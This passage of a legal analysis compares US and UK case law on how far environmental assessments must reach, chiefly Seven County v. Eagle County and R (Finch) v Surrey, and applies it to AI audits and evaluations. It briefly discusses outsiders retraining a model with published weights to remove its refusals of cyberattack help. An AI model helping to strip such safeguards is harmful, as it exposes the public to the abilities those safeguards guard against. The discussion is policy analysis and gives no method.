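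The duty of sufficient inquiry can cover other kinds of risk. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), in which a minister had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

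Judges apply the *Tameside* duty loosely. In *R (Khatun) v Newham* (2004), a case about housing for homeless people, the Court of Appeal held that the public body decides how to inquire and how thoroughly, as long as its choice is rational. Irrationality is also a separate ground of challenge, and it is hard to prove because the claimant must show that no reasonable body could have made the decision.

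Suppose a council buys software that flags possible benefit fraud. If the council tests it for racial bias but never considers disabled claimants, those claimants have a strong case under the equality duty. If the council tests it on 400 disabled people and critics think it needed 4,000, a judge would probably leave the sample size to the council. If the council never asks whether fraudsters could fool the software, a challenger would have to rely on *Tameside* and show that no reasonable council would have skipped the question.

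Claimants cannot use these grounds against a private developer that tests its own model too narrowly, because judicial review applies only to bodies exercising public functions. Claimants must sue promptly, and normally within three months. Judges must usually refuse a remedy if the result for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, an argument the Met raised in 2026. The time limit is less of an obstacle under the equality duty, since a body that keeps using untested software may be in continuing breach.

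## How far an assessment must reach: environmental review in the US and UK

In *Bridges*, the police had never looked into a known risk. Cases are harder when a public body has carried out an assessment but critics think it should have gone further. Courts have ruled on such disputes since the early 1970s under environmental laws, which make officials study a project's effects before they approve it. Lawyers will probably draw analogies to these rulings in disputes over AI audits. In two recent cases about oil, the US Supreme Court let an agency decide how far its study should reach, while the UK Supreme Court decided that question itself.

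### A railway and the oil it would carry

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve certain major projects. The statement must cover the project's significant effects and the feasible alternatives to it. NEPA does not dictate the decision, so an agency can approve a project even after finding that it would cause serious harm.

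The US Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway linking Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Oil producers had been trucking the basin's waxy crude out over mountain roads. In 2020 seven Utah counties applied to the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways.

The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published its final study in August 2021. The Supreme Court majority put the study's length at more than 3,600 pages, though the other three justices counted a 600-page report plus appendices and replies to comments. The Board examined the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air quality. It also estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04 and 0.1 per cent to global greenhouse gas emissions, the higher of which is about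 Sweden's share.

The Board did not fully analyse the drilling that the railway would encourage upstream, or the refining downstream on the Gulf Coast. It explained that it had no power over wells or refineries, that nobody had yet planned the new wells, and that it could not know which refineries would buy the oil. The law also obliges railways to carry any cargo on reasonable request. The Board approved the railway in December 2021. One member dissented because he thought the Board could refuse a railway whose whole purpose was to increase oil production.

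A Colorado county on the oil trains' route and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have analysed the drilling and refining more thoroughly, since both were reasonably foreseeable. It threw out the study and the approval.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted the Board's boundary

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in May 2025, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge which facts will help it decide, so judges should accept its choices about the depth and breadth of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He blamed intrusive judges for making agencies write longer studies and for delaying projects, even wind farms. He also held that a flawed study need not undo an approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency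 might have refused the project after a fuller study.

Kavanaugh gave a separate reason based on NEPA's wording. The Act concerns the "proposed action", which here was the railway. A new oil well was somebody else's project, and the Board had no authority over it. An agency may still have to study distant or much later effects of the project itself, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Kavanaugh admitted that it can be hard to tell where one project ends, for example when a developer builds houses beside a new ski resort at the same time. He said judges should then accept any reasonable line the agency draws.

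Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully refuse a railway because of what other people would do with its cargo, so a study of drilling and refining would not have helped it decide. She relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), which held that a road safety agency did not have to study pollution from Mexican trucks because the President had decided to admit them and the agency could not stop them.

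Under Sotomayor's approach, a judge first decides whether the statute lets the agency act on a particular effect. If it does, the agency may leave the effect out of its review only when it reasonably considers the connection too remote. She noted that an agency with more power to prevent harm has a greater duty to study it. The majority's approach gives less weight to that power, since it lets an agency leave out a separate project even if the project was foreseeable.

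Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, say the Court both required substantial deference to agencies and narrowed what they have to study. The narrowing has attracted the most criticism. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) argues that the limits on scope have no basis in NEPA's language. Kavanaugh cited the words "proposed action", but they do not settle whether new drilling is an effect of the railway.

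The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* points out that if the Board had refused the railway, the Court would readily have let owners of oil rights sue, because their loss would have been traceable to the refusal. That loss would have depended on the same railway and the same oil as the effects the Court treated as too remote to require study. The comparison suggests that "too remote" was more a policy judgement than a finding about causes. It does not prove the Court wrong, because deciding who may sue is different from deciding what an official must study.

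### An oil well in Surrey

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a plan to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill over 20 years. UK regulations based on an EU directive require an assessment of the "direct and indirect significant effects" of such a project before a council can grant planning permission. As with NEPA, the council may approve a harmful project once it has considered the assessment.

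Surrey County Council first told the developer to assess the global warming potential of the oil, but later accepted an assessment that covered only the greenhouse gases released at the well site. Sarah Finch, a local resident, applied for judicial review.

The High Court held that emissions from burning the oil were legally outside the assessment, and the Court of Appeal held that the council could choose whether to include them. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the council had to include them.

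Both sides agreed that the oil would be refined and eventually burned, and that the emissions would significantly affect the climate. The council could also estimate those emissions, which *Administrative Law Principles in Context* (Mills, 2024) puts at about 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On those facts, Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, thought it plain that the emissions were effects of the project. It did not matter that the oil would be burned elsewhere, because indirect effects often occur away from their source and greenhouse gases warm the planet wherever they are released.

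The High Court judge had worried that the same reasoning would force a steelworks to assess the emissions from every car and aircraft made with its steel. Lord Leggatt answered that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate was possible. Crude oil requires no such guesswork, and refining does not turn it into a different type of object.

He also rejected the argument that other regulators would deal with the emissions. According to *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a summary by Finch's solicitors, Leigh Day, he held that a planning authority must assess an effect even if it assumes other controls might reduce it. The developer controlled the emissions in the sense that no one could burn the oil if it stayed in the ground.

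### The dissent

Lord Sales, joined by Lord Richards, agreed with the High Court. He thought that emissions from burning fuel were not, on a natural reading, effects "of the project". He also objected that the directive leaves many planning decisions to local authorities, whereas central governments set policy on fuel emissions. A council that weighed these emissions would be making decisions that belonged to national politicians. He thought a duty to assess them would also impose disproportionate costs. Stephenson Harwood's *Scope 3 Emissions Reporting* gives his example of a refinery, whose emissions officials would count in the oil well's assessment and again in the refinery's own.

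Mills doubts the objection about local councils because a government minister can take over a planning decision. The objection about cost was weaker in this case than it is in general, because the council had produced its estimate without much trouble.

Townsend, who had represented the council, wrote in *Making sense of the decision in Finch* that the ruling had "certainly broken new ground". In September 2024 the High Court relied on *Finch* when it quashed permission for a new coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. But Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025) described the effects on later cases up to January 2025 as "relatively limited", which fits the majority's emphasis on the special character of oil.

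### Why the two courts differed

Some of the difference comes from the facts. Surrey's council could have refused permission because of the emissions, while the Board, at least in the view of the three concurring justices, could not. The Board had also published an estimate of the emissions, which the Surrey assessment lacked. The British regulations expressly cover indirect effects, and the NEPA provision at issue in *Seven County* was less explicit.

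The courts also disagreed about who should decide how far an assessment must reach. All five British judges, including the dissenters, rejected the Court of Appeal's view that two councils could reasonably give opposite answers about the same oil. Kavanaugh accepted that agencies could set different limits. If he had judged the Surrey case, he would probably have called the refinery a separate project and upheld the council's decision.

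### The meaning of a statute and the reach of a study

An assessor's choice of scope can depend on what the law means, which judges decide, or on what is worth studying, which judges may leave to officials. Kavanaugh illustrated the difference with NEPA's requirement that a study be "detailed". A court decides what that word means, but the agency decides which details a particular study needs.

Four older rulings set the rules around that choice in the United States.

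In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overturned a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although a statute can still give an agency discretion over some matters.

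When an agency uses such discretion, it has to explain its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the national road safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. A judge applying this test asks only whether the agency's choice was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether it was the best one.

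Judges are most cautious about second-guessing scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not significantly affect the environment, though nobody could be sure of this. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, noting that the Commission had considered the uncertainty openly, and held that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must be at its "most deferential".

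The same Commission had won an earlier dispute over procedure in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The D.C. Circuit had found the Commission's hearings on nuclear waste inadequate, although the Commission had followed the procedures the law required. The Supreme Court held that judges generally may not add procedures of their own.

The parties can dispute which of these rules applies. A challenger will claim that the agency misread the statute, seeking fresh review under *Loper Bright*, and the agency will reply that it only chose what to study. Whether drilling counts as an effect of a railway is partly a question of what the statute means and partly a question of what to study. Foley Hoag's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have “Substantial” Discretion* observes that *Seven County* raises important questions about deference on such mixed issues.

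British judges have a similar problem, and Lord Leggatt suggested a test for it. If reasonable people who understand a term could still disagree about whether it applies, as with a term that calls for a value judgement, the judge asks only whether the official's answer was reasonable. Otherwise the judge decides whether the answer was correct. Mills doubts that the test is as neutral as it sounds, since Lord Leggatt also considered the importance of climate information and of consistency between councils.

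If this test were applied to AI laws, whether a model passed 10^26 computing operations would be a question with one right answer. Deciding which materials are "reasonably necessary" for an Illinois audit would be a value judgement. The EU's definition of systemic risk involves both kinds of question.

### Must an evaluation cover versions that others modify?

Congress has not passed a law requiring an agency to assess "the effects of releasing" a frontier model before allowing the release, but suppose it had. A company wants to publish the weights of a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. The agency tests the model, finds that it reliably refuses, and approves the release. Critics object that outsiders will soon retrain the model to stop it refusing, and that the agency should have tested a copy retrained that way.

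Under the majority's reasoning in *Seven County*, the company would describe each altered copy as a separate project, made later by a stranger, somewhere else and outside the agency's control. The critics would compare the danger to run-off, arguing that the ability to help with an attack is already in the published weights and retraining only exposes it. A court would probably treat this as a grey area and defer to an agency that chose not to test altered copies. It should defer equally to an agency that did test them, since Sotomayor noted that deference also covers decisions to include an effect.

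The critics would have a stronger case under Sotomayor's reasoning. The agency in this example can refuse a release because of what others would do with the model, so it would have to consider altered copies unless it could reasonably call the danger from them too remote.

Under the four older rulings, the judge would decide whether "effects" can legally include the acts of people who alter a model. If it can, the agency would have to explain why it left out altered copies, and would probably lose if it ignored evidence that people had quickly removed the safeguards from similar models. The judge would give great deference to a prediction that few attackers would bother to do this. The judge could not order the agency to hire outside testers if no statute required it.

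A court following *Finch* would look at how certain the change is, whether it makes the model a different kind of thing, and whether an assessor can estimate the result. The answers vary with the kind of change:

| What others do to the model | Closer to oil or to steel? |
|---|---|
| Remove the refusals from a model with published weights | Oil. With a popular model somebody is almost certain to do it, the underlying abilities stay much the same, and evaluators can remove the refusals themselves and measure the result |
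| Train it further on specialist data, such as laboratory methods for handling viruses | Uncertain. The abilities may be new and depend on the data, though evaluators could try the data that is publicly available |
| Retrain a closed model through the developer's own service | Uncertain. The developer can monitor and block changes, so they are not inevitable, but it can easily test for them |
| Build it into an ordinary product, such as customer service software | Steel. There are too many possible products to assess |

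Even for the case that resembles oil, *Finch* is an imperfect precedent. The majority could treat the question as having one answer because both sides agreed that the oil would burn and that the emissions would matter. An AI developer would accept that somebody will remove the model's refusals but dispute that serious harm will follow. A British judge might then decide that the assessment must cover altered copies, but let the agency judge how much testing those copies need.

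A legislature can avoid most of this argument by stating in the law whether evaluators must test the model with its safeguards removed.

### Where the analogy fails

The deference in *Seven County* applies to public agencies. Congress gives them discretion, and federal judges review how they use it under the Administrative Procedure Act. Private firms carry out many AI audits under state law. An Illinois auditor has no such delegated discretion, so a judge deciding whether an audit satisfied section 10(d) would have no reason to defer to the auditor's view of what the section covers. The auditor's choice of tests and samples would be evidence of professional practice, which the other side's experts could dispute.

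A developer that cited *Seven County* to defend a narrow audit would also be in a different position from the Board, which set the scope of the review in that case. The developer is more like the railway's backers, who had applied for permission. State judges do not have to follow the ruling when they interpret state laws, and they have their own rules on deference, as the New York and California cases show.

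Another difference is that an environmental study predicts what a project will do, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to run tests with the safeguards removed, the auditor must check that it ran them. If the framework does not mention altered copies of the model, the audit does not have to cover them just because they are foreseeable. The reasoning in *Finch* fits evaluations, which are meant to discover what a model could do, much better than compliance audits.

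Illinois's audit also does not inform any official's decision to approve a model, because developers need no approval. Kavanaugh's main test, whether information would be useful to the agency's decision, therefore cannot be applied. Lord Leggatt's concern that the public should know the consequences is easier to apply, since the public can read a redacted audit report. But *Finch* was about informing people before the council decided, and an audit report may appear long after a model's release.

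In the oil cases, a county, environmental groups and a local resident went to court seeking a wider assessment. The Illinois Act does not let parties like these sue.

The analogy is closer when a public body sets the scope. EU judges already review the AI Office's technical choices only for manifest error, a standard about as strict as the US one. In the United States, *Seven County* would be most useful to a federal agency with statutory power to decide what AI evaluations cover. If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act and let an agency write scope rules for the auditors it licenses, a developer could challenge those rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency could rely on much the same deference that the Surface Transportation Board received, even though private firms would carry out the audits.
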